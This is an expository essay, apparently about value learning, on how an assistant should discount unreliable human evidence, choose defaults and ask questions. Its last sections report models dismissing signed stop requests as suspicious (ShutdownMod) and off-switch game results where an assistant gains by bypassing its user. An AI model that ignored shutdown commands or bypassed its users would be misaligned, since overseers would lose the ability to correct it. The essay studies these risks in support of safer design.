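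The easy points cause the trouble because the blend's confident predictions at the origin are so accurate that they outweigh its poor predictions elsewhere. In a larger version of the experiment, the blend had beaten the best single model after about 90 points by a margin that had a probability below e^(−30) under the learner's own assumptions. Its squared error was meanwhile about three times that of the best model. Doubling the number of available variables from 50 to 100 made ordinary Bayes take far longer to recover but hardly affected SafeBayes. When the assumption about noise was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause this problem.

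SafeBayes would not correct the email assistant's error. The best single predictor of a user who accepts 60 percent is "short", so the method favors whichever η reaches "short" soonest. Averaged over many such users, that is η = 1, so the odds stay at 6,200 to 1. In the regression, the closest hypothesis contained the right curve, and the only problem was that ordinary Bayes failed to find it. A learner inferring wishes may find the closest hypothesis easily and still be wrong, as it would be with a rushed user who wants detailed drafts. Where the closest hypothesis is bad at the task, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend designing a new model or changing the loss instead.

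### How other methods choose, and where they disagree

Wu and Martin (2020) compared four methods on the same simulated data in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. One set of simulations again used a regression whose model wrongly assumed constant noise. For each method, they recorded the average η and the *coverage*, which is how often a region that should contain the right answer 95 percent of the time actually did. The table gives their results for the most severe misspecification with 100 observations.

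| Method | What it tries to match | Average η | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 95 percent coverage on resampled data | 0.54 | 98% |
| SafeBayes | Good predictions from random draws | 0.75 | 87% |
| Holmes and Walker | The information an update would bring if the model were right | 0.94 | 80% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | The spread of estimates from reweighted data | 2.45 | 38% |

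One method nearly halved the weight of the evidence and another more than doubled it. The estimates were equally accurate under all four methods, so the choice of η affected only the learner's confidence. The methods agreed more closely with 400 observations, but their values of η still ranged from 0.53 to 1.25. They largely agreed when the misspecification was mild.

Another of Wu and Martin's experiments is more like the drafts, because its data are yes-or-no reports from people. Simulated patients say whether a treatment helped, and the learner estimates how much patients must improve before they notice. With the most badly wrong model, all four methods had coverage of 73 to 75 percent for 100 patients and 23 to 29 percent for 400. The extra data narrowed the learner's range around the wrong threshold, and no method chose a rate that prevented this.

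Wu and Martin found a remedy, which was to drop the probability model and score each threshold directly by how many patients it misclassified. With that score, Syring and Martin's method restored coverage to about 96 percent, although SafeBayes reached only 62 percent for 400 patients. Wu and Martin could use this score because the threshold is defined as the one that best separates the patients' reports. A value learner can't simply copy this, because acceptances don't define a wish in that way. If it scored wishes by how well they sorted acceptances, it would be assuming the link between the two that is in doubt.

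The methods also differ in the long run. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a learner whose model leaves out one relevant variable, much like an assistant that doesn't track tone. As the data grew, SafeBayes and a method based on squared prediction error settled on a constant η, while a method that scores the blend's predictions on held-out points sent η toward zero at roughly 1/n. A constant η only delays certainty, but an η that shrinks like 1/n keeps the total weight of the evidence fixed, as coarsening does. η probably shrinks because the missing variable makes outcomes more scattered than the model allows, and the learner can widen its predictions only by remaining unsure.

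The posterior predictive checks described earlier offer another way to choose η. Zafar and Nicholls take the lowest value at which such a check passes at the 10 percent level. This improved predictions in every example they tried, all of which used a model of how the meanings of words change over time, but they say it is easy to construct cases where it fails. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) gives an important one, the standard linear model with Gaussian noise, in which the check can't distinguish between learning rates.

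Discounting evidence can also hide a poor fit, as the drafts example shows. At η = 1, a check on the number of acceptances gave a p-value of about 0.0002. At η = 0.1, the assistant has 29 percent belief in "detailed", so about 29 percent of its simulated histories contain 60 acceptances or fewer, and the check passes. It passes at the 10 percent level for any η below about 0.25. Neither hypothesis fits the user any better than before. The check passes only because the assistant's predictions have become vague enough to include the record, so a designer should test fit before discounting.

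*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) explains that putting a prior on η and estimating it by Bayes' rule isn't justified when the same data are used to estimate everything else, but that it can work with held-out data. The designer then has to choose a criterion for judging η on the held-out data. One of the paper's criteria favors beliefs that include the pseudo-true hypothesis, and the other favors good predictions. For a value learner, held-out acceptances would only measure how well the assistant predicts acceptances. Direct answers or verified outcomes would be better because they are evidence about what the person wants.

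Lee and colleagues also describe work on discounting an old data set when analyzing a new one, for example when doctors have results for adults and want to treat children. If the two groups differ, the estimated weight on the old data goes to zero as both data sets grow. An assistant could similarly discount a user's drafts from last year when the user's preferences may have changed.

None of these experiments inferred what anyone wanted. The closest evidence from people is Bobu and colleagues' study of pushes, in which the robot in effect used a separate learning rate for each push. That worked, but it relied on recorded pushes with known purposes. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) gives little reason for optimism when nothing similar is available. It proposes another rule, but repeats Wu and Martin's finding that no single method resolves severe misspecification.

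### Limiting the effect of a single odd choice

A learning rate discounts all the evidence equally. Sometimes only a few observations are bad, such as a slip of the finger or a session when a colleague was using the system, and these can do disproportionate harm because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose one hypothesis says the user loves short drafts and accepts 99.9 percent of them without edits, while the "detailed" hypothesis gives an edit a probability of 0.7. A single accidental edit then multiplies the odds in favor of "detailed" over the first hypothesis by 700.

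*Robust losses* replace log loss with something that grows more slowly. Lee and colleagues use a family whose setting statisticians call β. It has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient, so the letter b stands for it here. If a hypothesis gives outcome x the probability P(x), its loss is

−P(x)^(b−1) / (b − 1) + (1/b) Σ P(x′)^b

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. As b approaches 1, this becomes log loss apart from a constant. At b = 2, no single observation can change the difference between two hypotheses by more than 1 when there are only two outcomes. The accidental edit then multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

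For the original 100 drafts, the change accomplishes little. At b = 2, each acceptance adds 0.45 to the log-odds on "short" and each edit subtracts 0.55, so the total is 5 and the odds are about 150 to 1. The verdict still reverses near 55 percent acceptance, almost the same point as before. The lower odds aren't a sign of better judgment, because, as Jewson points out, multiplying a loss by a constant changes the learner's certainty but not which hypothesis it favors. A designer who adopts a robust loss therefore still has to set a learning rate. A robust loss also wastes some information when the model is right.

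These losses are useful against outliers, but unread acceptances are too ordinary to be outliers. Grünwald and van Ommen observed something similar in their regression, where the harmful points were "in-liers" that lay exactly on the correct curve, so a loss that gives surprising points less weight would have left them at full weight.

### Treating unreliability as one more hypothesis

Some Bayesians would object to these adjustments. They would argue that if the designer suspects the acceptances mean nothing, that suspicion is a hypothesis, and the learner should include it and update as usual. Miller and Dunson partly agree. They say that modeling the corruption would be the most sensible approach if it were easy, and they offer coarsening for cases where it isn't.

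For the drafts it is easy. Add a hypothesis that acceptance is unrelated to the user's wishes and happens at some unknown rate a, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of a particular sequence with 60 acceptances and 40 edits is then

∫ a⁶⁰(1 − a)⁴⁰ da = 60! × 40! / 101! ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻³¹

Under "short", the probability of the same sequence is 0.8⁶⁰ × 0.2⁴⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻³⁴. The new hypothesis makes the sequence about 4,300 times as probable. If the assistant gives it a prior probability of 5 percent and divides the rest evenly, it ends up 99.8 percent sure that the acceptances are unrelated to what the user wants. Unrelated acceptances aren't evidence for either wish, so the overall odds between short and detailed drafts return to almost exactly even. Applying Bayes' rule at full strength has led the assistant to refuse the update. The exact prior hardly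 matters, because any prior above about 1 in 8,500 makes "unrelated" the most probable explanation.

The table compares the odds on short drafts under each approach, starting from even odds.

| Drafts accepted | Ordinary Bayes | η = 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 20 | With "unrelated" at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 6,200 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 9 × 10³⁷ | 6,200 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 18,000 | 2.7 | 690 | 23 |
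| 100 of 100 | 4 × 10⁴² | 18,000 | 13 million | 1.0 |
| 80 of 100 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 210 | 7,300 | 190 |

The extra hypothesis works on long records, where the fixed rate fails, and on unbroken runs of acceptance, where coarsening fails. It even helps with the 10 unread drafts. "Short" explains them slightly better than "unrelated" does, but the small remaining chance that the acceptances mean nothing keeps the odds at 23 to 1. As the run continues, that chance grows and the odds fall back to even.

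But the extra hypothesis can lead the assistant to discard good evidence along with bad. If the user did want short drafts and made the 40 edits because of tone, the assistant has discarded real information in the acceptances. A designer can reduce this problem by giving each setting, such as emails to clients and emails to colleagues, its own chance of being unreliable. The extra hypothesis also protects only against faults that someone thought to specify. Tempering is cruder, but it doesn't require a theory of what went wrong.

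No approach in the table gets the last row right if the user wanted detailed drafts all along but was rushed enough to accept 80 percent of the short ones. That record is what "short" predicts, and it is about ten times less likely under "unrelated." Both discounts still leave odds of hundreds or thousands to 1 in favor of the wrong wish. Only evidence other than the acceptances, such as reading times, could help.

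### Why a low β is different from a low η

The rationality coefficient β also controls how much a learner takes from behavior, and at zero both β and η leave the prior unchanged. Between the extremes they differ. Tempering the noisily rational formula gives

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / [Σ exp(β · r(c′))]^η

while multiplying β by η gives

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / Σ exp(ηβ · r(c′))

The two expressions have the same numerator but different normalizing terms. Lowering β makes the learner expect people to choose more haphazardly, whereas lowering η leaves each hypothesis's predictions unchanged and gives less weight to how accurate they were.

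Lowering β sometimes has the same effect as lowering η. If one wish makes accepting a draft better by one unit and the other makes it worse by one unit, the normalizing terms are equal and cancel, so halving β changes the odds exactly as halving η does. The effects differ when one hypothesis involves a stronger preference than the other. Suppose the assistant compares a strong liking for short drafts, worth 2 units, with indifference, and the user accepts 60 of 100. At β = 1, the strong liking predicts 88 acceptances and indifference predicts 50, so the odds favor indifference by about 14 billion to 1. With η = 0.2, they still favor indifference, but by only about 107 to 1. With β = 0.2 instead, the strong liking predicts 60 acceptances, and the odds become 7.5 to 1 in its favor. If the hypotheses start at even odds, lowering β can change which one leads, while lowering η only brings the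 odds closer to even.

Estimating β may not make η unnecessary. Grünwald and van Ommen keep a separate η even in models with a fitted scale setting that, like β, has its own normalizing term. Grünwald had suggested in earlier papers that the scale setting alone would be enough, but he and van Ommen say this was wrong.

Their experiments also suggest that a standard Bayesian method can choose η badly. In one type of regression, 1/η acts exactly like a penalty on large coefficients. Such a penalty is called *regularization*, and it keeps a learner from fitting noise. Grünwald and van Ommen set the penalty to the value that made the observed data most probable, which is a standard Bayesian method. The penalty was far too small, and the predictions were terrible. The method evaluates the blend, so it can be misled in the same way as ordinary Bayes. In another version of the experiment, the same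 procedure amounted to estimating the amount of noise in the data, and it failed there too.

Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates a noise setting by Bayes' rule, so it may infer too high a β and learn too much from people it misunderstands. This extends a finding about regression to robots that infer wishes, and neither group tested it. It may not hold, because the regression failures involved dozens of variables that the learner could blend, whereas the robot in the coffee experiment chose among only 19 possible wishes. The robot's warning flag could also work even if the estimate of β were somewhat too high. The danger would be greater for an assistant that considers thousands of possible wishes. A designer could test for it by assigning people known goals, letting the assistant infer both the goals and β from their choices, and counting how often the goals it rated 90 percent likely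 were correct.

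## Deciding to refuse and choosing a default

A discount weakens a wrong lesson, but the assistant may still act on it. Past some level of doubt it does better to leave the evidence out, and a designer can calculate that level from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that a piece of evidence is unreliable, W the loss from learning something false, and M the loss from missing something true. Updating costs qW on average and refusing costs (1 − q)M, so the assistant should refuse when

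q > M / (W + M)

Suppose a false belief about draft length would do 9 units of harm, because it would spoil many later emails, while missing a true preference would do 1 unit, because the user would go on making a few edits. The threshold is then 10 percent. If q is 20 percent, the expected harm is 1.8 from updating and 0.8 from refusing. Asking the user is better than either if the question gets a correct answer and the time and patience it takes amount to 0.3 units of harm.

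Both losses depend on the default, which the assistant acts on when it refuses to update. If the default already suits the user, the assistant has less to gain from the evidence and more to lose, so the threshold drops. A designer therefore has to choose the default before calculating the threshold. W is an average because bad evidence sometimes points to the right answer by luck.

### Classifiers that may decline to answer

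*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces a similar problem, when a classifier should decline to answer, to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under *Chow's rule*, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − c. At c = 0.2, for example, it answers only if that probability is at least 80 percent.

For a value learner, the two possible answers are "this evidence is reliable" and "this evidence is unreliable". Updating amounts to giving one answer and refusing amounts to giving the other. Asking the user is the equivalent of declining, because it costs the same whichever answer is true. With unequal losses, the assistant should ask when

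c/W < q < 1 − c/M

In the example, the system should update if q is below about 3 percent, ask if q is between 3 and 70 percent, and refuse without asking if q is higher.

Applying Chow's rule to the assistant's belief about the wish instead would be a mistake, because after the 100 drafts the assistant is 99.98 percent sure of "short" and would never decline. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a rule based on a model's own confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. Calculating the value of a question from q avoids the problem described at the start, where a wrongly certain assistant has no reason to ask.

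Answers can be wrong too. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies personalized assistants that have to tell a real change of preference from a memory that an attacker planted. When every mistake costs 1, it shows that the assistant should ask if its chance of error exceeds the cost of the question plus the error rate of the answer. With the losses used here, a question whose answer is wrong with probability ε costs

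0.3 + ε(1.8 + 0.8)

At ε = 10 percent the total is 0.56, and asking is still the best choice. Once ε passes about 19 percent, refusing has the lower total. The proof in *CAPTURE* assumes one fixed error rate for all answers, and the paper doesn't offer it as evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

### Stakes and second chances

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case. A value learner needs the same flexibility. If a user reviews every draft and can undo a bad one with a click, W might be 1 and the threshold 50 percent. If the assistant sends emails without review, W might be 99 and the threshold 1 percent. Similarly, *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more uncertainty affects whether people ask each other questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues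 add that an assistant may do best to act directly on a request if the user can easily correct the result.

Designers have some control over W and M. Saving a copy of the assistant's beliefs before each update makes a false lesson easier to undo, which lowers W. Storing refused evidence lets the assistant use it later if it turns out to be sound, which lowers M.

Some losses are permanent, though. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. They describe a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside help, a learner can find out which is which only by risking the bad one.

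In the approach of Plaut and colleagues, the learner asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and acts alone in situations similar to those it has seen. They prove that the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. But progress may be slow. If situations differ along n dimensions, the bound on total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, who may be mistaken.

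### Why q is hard to estimate

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which nobody does in practice. In the example of the 10 unread drafts, the decision depends on how the designer defines bad evidence and how likely they assume it is. Suppose they give it a prior probability of 5 percent. If "bad evidence" means a user who accepts everything unread, q rises to about 50 percent after 10 acceptances. If it means a user who accepts drafts at some unknown rate unrelated to their wishes, q rises to only about 8 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, the assistant should refuse in the first case and update in the second. Raising the prior from 5 to 7 percent would reverse the decision in the second case.

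Estimates of q are also likely to be too low when a missing hypothesis is mistaken for slight noise, a weakness Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in their test.

The designer only needs to know which side of the threshold q is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule, noting that at c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether a label's probability is 88 or 96 percent. A designer can estimate q by taking a random sample of past cases and checking whether the behavior meant what the learner took it to mean, using direct answers or verified outcomes.

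If the true value of q is 20 percent, about 100 such cases will put its estimate 2.5 standard errors above a threshold of 10 percent. If the true value is 2 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, reaching the same confidence takes about 1,200 cases. High stakes therefore make it harder to measure q precisely enough.

### Checking after every draft

An assistant in daily use can test its evidence after every draft, but repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely, because each check can produce one even if the fit test has a false alarm rate of only 5 percent. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between political candidates at random. They ran an ordinary test for a preference about the candidates' region after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The test found a preference at some point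 in about 35 percent of the surveys.

Tests based on *e-values* avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A bettor who starts with one unit and keeps reinvesting can't expect to make money in a fair game, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false. The bettor's running total is called an *e-process*. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however often the assistant checks.

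Suppose the assistant tests "short", which predicts that the user accepts 80 percent of short drafts, by betting that the real rate is 60 percent. Each acceptance multiplies the total by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each edit multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. If "short" is true, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the user really accepts 60 percent, the total will typically reach 20 after about 29 drafts and 35,000 after 100.

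A fit test has to reject every available hypothesis, so the assistant also bets against "detailed" and raises the alarm only when the smaller of the two totals reaches 20. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the general method for testing a set of hypotheses. It also explains that a designer who can't guess the real rate in advance can spread the initial stake over many possible rates. Spreading it evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 gives a total of about 4,300 against "short" after the 100 drafts. This is the same comparison as the earlier one between "unrelated" and "short", so an assistant that includes the "unrelated" hypothesis already has most of what it needs for the test. The alarm takes about 45 drafts instead of 29, because part of the stake is on wrong rates.

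The protection reduces sensitivity somewhat. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares e-values with a conventional method in which checks are planned in advance. In simulated trials with five checks, the conventional method detected a real effect 87 percent of the time and e-values 69 percent. With a check after every pair of patients, the conventional method detected it 10 percent of the time and e-values 75 percent. E-values therefore suit an assistant that monitors continuously, while a designer who reviews the data once a quarter may prefer the conventional method.

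Developers can apply the same idea to language models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which scores a model's work after each step and raises an alarm when the scores so far are at least 1/α times as likely in failed runs as in successful ones.

According to Ramdas and colleagues, a Bayesian analysis doesn't need to correct q for repeated checks if the prior expresses someone's real beliefs from before the data arrived. They warn of trouble when people use priors chosen for convenience to test hypotheses with adjustable settings. An e-value's guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on a prior for how often evidence is bad.

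That guarantee serves a different purpose from the cost rule. Suppose "short" and "unrelated" are the only explanations, with a 5 percent prior on "unrelated". An e-value of 20 against "short" then raises q to about 51 percent, but q passes the 10 percent threshold at an e-value of only about 2.1. An alarm set that low could go off falsely for almost half of users whose evidence is sound. The cost rule allows this because it assumes that a needless refusal does little harm. That assumption is reasonable for setting aside a few drafts, but an assistant that is about to stop learning from someone for months should wait for stronger evidence.

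### When to start learning again

A refusal should end when its cause does. If the designer adds a missing feature or learns that a colleague was using the account, the assistant can learn from the stored drafts that the fault didn't affect. Often nobody finds the cause, so the assistant has to judge from new behavior whether its evidence is reliable again.

The old e-process is a poor guide to when learning can resume, because it still includes all the earlier evidence. After climbing to 35,000, it would need about 82 drafts from a user who now behaves exactly as "short" predicts to fall back to 20. Methods for detecting changes restart the test instead. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses such restarts to monitor models that predict which borrowers will default. The email assistant could start a new test that bets in the opposite direction, against a 60 percent acceptance rate and in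 favor of 80 percent. If the user does accept 80 percent of drafts, the new test's total will typically reach 20 after about 33 drafts, and learning can resume.

The assistant shouldn't learn from those 33 drafts, because a lucky run of acceptances would also pass the test. It also can't rely on acceptances alone if the original fault didn't make the fit look bad. For example, if it stopped learning because the user wasn't reading the drafts, it should resume when reading times recover.

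Requiring strong evidence both to stop and to resume keeps the assistant from switching back and forth with every draft. The same approach works for q. The assistant might refuse to update when q rises above 10 percent and resume only when q falls below 5 percent. Between those thresholds, it would keep doing whatever it was already doing.

The assistant can still switch back and forth if, for example, a user accepts 70 percent of drafts, because that rate is about midway between the two descriptions and chance alone would eventually set off each test in turn. The designer can raise the threshold each time, such as by requiring a total of 40 for the first stop, 80 for the second and 160 for the third. The chance of a false stop is then at most 2.5 percent the first time, 1.25 percent the second and so on, which adds up to no more than 5 percent however many times the assistant restarts. Each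 doubling delays a justified stop by only about seven drafts. If the assistant keeps switching even then, it probably has no hypothesis that fits this user.

### What to act on in the meantime

While it refuses to learn, the assistant still has to write something. Each possible default rests on an assumption of its own.

| Default | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | The designer's starting beliefs suit this user | It repeats the designer's mistakes |
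| The last trusted estimate | The user hasn't changed, and the fault came later | The estimate is out of date or already corrupted |
| The literal instruction | The user's words cover what matters | The assistant carries out a slip or an omission exactly |
| A cautious plan | At least one hypothesis is close to the truth | The plan gives up good options |
| Inaction | Doing nothing is harmless | A deadline passes, or a job is left half done |
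| A question | The user knows the answer and has time to give it | The answer is wrong, or the user tires of questions |

The last trusted estimate is often the best default for a long-standing user, but it has to predate the drafts that led to the alarm. In the example, the alarm takes about 29 drafts to go off, and by then the odds on "short" have typically risen to about 13 to 1. The assistant should restore the beliefs it held before those drafts. If it stopped learning because the user's preferences had changed, the old estimate is the wrong default, even if it was once well supported.

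A literal instruction has the advantage of being recent and specific. Milli and colleagues' robot falls back on literal instructions when it fails its trial period. The case for following an instruction literally is clearest when the instruction is to stop. But "make this shorter" doesn't specify whether the assistant may cut the deadline from the second paragraph. Written rules from the developer can fill some of these gaps, though they also reflect the developer's own assumptions.

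Whether inaction is safe depends on the task. An assistant that leaves an email unsent usually does little harm, unless the email was due that day. A robot that stops while carrying one end of a table may leave its partner unable to support the table alone.

### A plan for several hypotheses at once

A cautious plan is one that turns out acceptably under many hypotheses. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a way to make such plans when a designer has written a reward function that may be incomplete. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass but doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive through lava.

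Their robot instead treats the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a function that works well by her own standards in the places where she tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the average true reward the robot would earn in the test setting by following the written function. A function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior where there is no lava, so Alice's choice isn't evidence about lava, and the robot stays uncertain about it.

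The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case score. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. This held even when it had no lava detector and worked only from 50 raw measurements of the terrain. The task became much harder when the measurements first passed through a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

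Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. They also don't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one. So a cautious plan protects against picking the wrong hypothesis from a list, but not reliably when every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

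### Why no default is neutral

A cautious plan might seem to favor nobody, but it depends on a choice about how to measure losses. Suppose the assistant can write drafts of three lengths, with these values to the user:

| Draft | If the user wants short drafts | If the user wants detailed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 10 | 0 |
| 200 words | 7 | 7 |
| 300 words | 0 | 10 |

The 200-word draft has the best worst case, at 7. Now suppose the designer scores each draft relative to the 100-word draft. The 100-word draft scores 0 under both hypotheses, the 200-word draft scores −3 or +7, and the 300-word draft scores −10 or +10. The 100-word draft now has the best worst case. If the designer uses the 300-word draft as the reference point, the cautious choice is the 300-word draft. The user's preferences are the same in every case.

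Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and tried several reference points. With its starting position as the reference point, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using its typical behavior in training worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

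Someone had to choose the prior, although it looks even more neutral because the assistant seems to add nothing to it. Suppose the designer tries the assistant on 50 colleagues, finds that 40 want short drafts, and sets every user's prior at 4 to 1 in favor of short drafts. If only 30 percent of the public want short drafts, an assistant that refuses to learn will send them to the 70 percent who don't.

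Starting at even odds doesn't remove the problem, because the assistant still has to send one kind of draft, and what counts as even depends on how the designer lists the hypotheses. "Short" starts with a probability of one half if the only alternative is "detailed", but one third if the list separates "detailed and formal" from "detailed and casual".

The same colleagues may also have supplied the data for the human model. If so, the model may be worst at predicting the behavior of the same people whose wishes the prior describes worst. The assistant would then refuse to learn most often from the users who most need it to, and an overall refusal rate would not show this. A designer should compare refusal rates, and how well the default serves people, across groups of users.

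### Questions that name the doubt

Asking the user is the only default that brings in new information, but its usefulness depends on the question. A common method is to ask the question that removes the most uncertainty. This can waste the user's time, because some uncertainty doesn't affect what the system should do. An assistant that writes plain-text emails doesn't need to know the user's favorite font, and under Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' rule it wouldn't ask.

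It also helps to tell people what the system is unsure about. In a study by Merker and colleagues, 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug, and the robot asked for more demonstrations after learning too little about one feature. When it named that feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it simply asked for more demonstrations, the reward ended up 0.018 worse than before it asked, and when it first showed people what it would currently do, the reward ended up 0.016 worse. The gain from naming the feature is small, and the robot always named the right one, which it might not do in ordinary use.

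Merker and colleagues tested their method, which learns from choices between two paths, on 12 people. Erasing the doubtful part of the robot's belief and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked better than either alone. Telling people what to focus on also reduced the effort they reported, although they didn't clearly prefer being told.

The method depends on the robot correctly identifying which features people neglected. In simulations, when the robot wrongly decided that people had neglected a feature, it erased good evidence and did worse until people's answers replaced that evidence. Explanations that kept people focused on a single neglected feature also stopped helping after a while, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the others.

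Users can answer only so many questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on one person's attention. When an agent searches for missing information itself, that person is free to help with other tasks. When it does ask, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. The email assistant might look through earlier messages to the same client before asking about tone.

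Questions can also affect the evidence that comes after them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. If the assistant asks about length and the user then accepts the next draft, they may have accepted it partly because they were asked. The assistant should learn from the user's reply about length and give the acceptance less weight than usual.

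## Keeping a refusal to learn from becoming a refusal to obey

Under the rule in the last section, the assistant ignored evidence that had more than a 10 percent chance of being unreliable. Suppose the user, whose behavior has been erratic all month, now types "stop sending emails". If the assistant applies the same rule to that message, it may decide the message was probably a slip and keep sending them. A system that can judge human behavior unreliable can also judge a correction or a shutdown command unreliable, and people need those commands most when the system's judgment is wrong.

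Language models already dismiss some stop commands as suspicious. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm who sent the request. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In the set with the most failures, the models called the request suspicious in 39 percent of the failing responses, though they had checked the signature in few of those.

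### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have its own reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims at whatever the person wants but isn't sure how much the action is worth to her. Being off is worth 0.

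Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the original game. Rob, a robot assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice answers rationally, she accepts 60 percent of the time, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

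0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Rob gains 8 units because Alice blocks only the bookings she would dislike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

The gain shrinks as Rob becomes more certain, and it can disappear if Alice makes mistakes. The last column of the table shows how often she can give the wrong answer before Rob does better by not asking.

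| Rob's belief about the booking | Book at once | Wait for a rational Alice | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyze a noisily rational person. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

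σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and a correction is any case where she overrules the robot's best guess. If her choices have nothing to do with the action's value, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. A robot that has set β to 0 for someone treats that person's choices this way, so it learns nothing about the action's value when they press the off switch. If Rob modeled Alice as rejecting 40 percent of bookings at random, waiting would be worth 6 in the first row instead of 18, and Rob would book without asking. Refusing to learn from a person therefore removes the incentive that was supposed to make the robot obey.

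A designer could try to preserve the incentive by keeping the robot very unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has file-deletion code and can see whether the code suits old or new operating systems, but only the user knows which system she has. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

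| | Code for old systems | Code for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So even a helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user can do better by sometimes bypassing her. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. An assistant that could tell the user everything it had observed could always defer without loss, but that would be hard for a system that works much faster than its user can read.

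### Errors that remove the reason to defer

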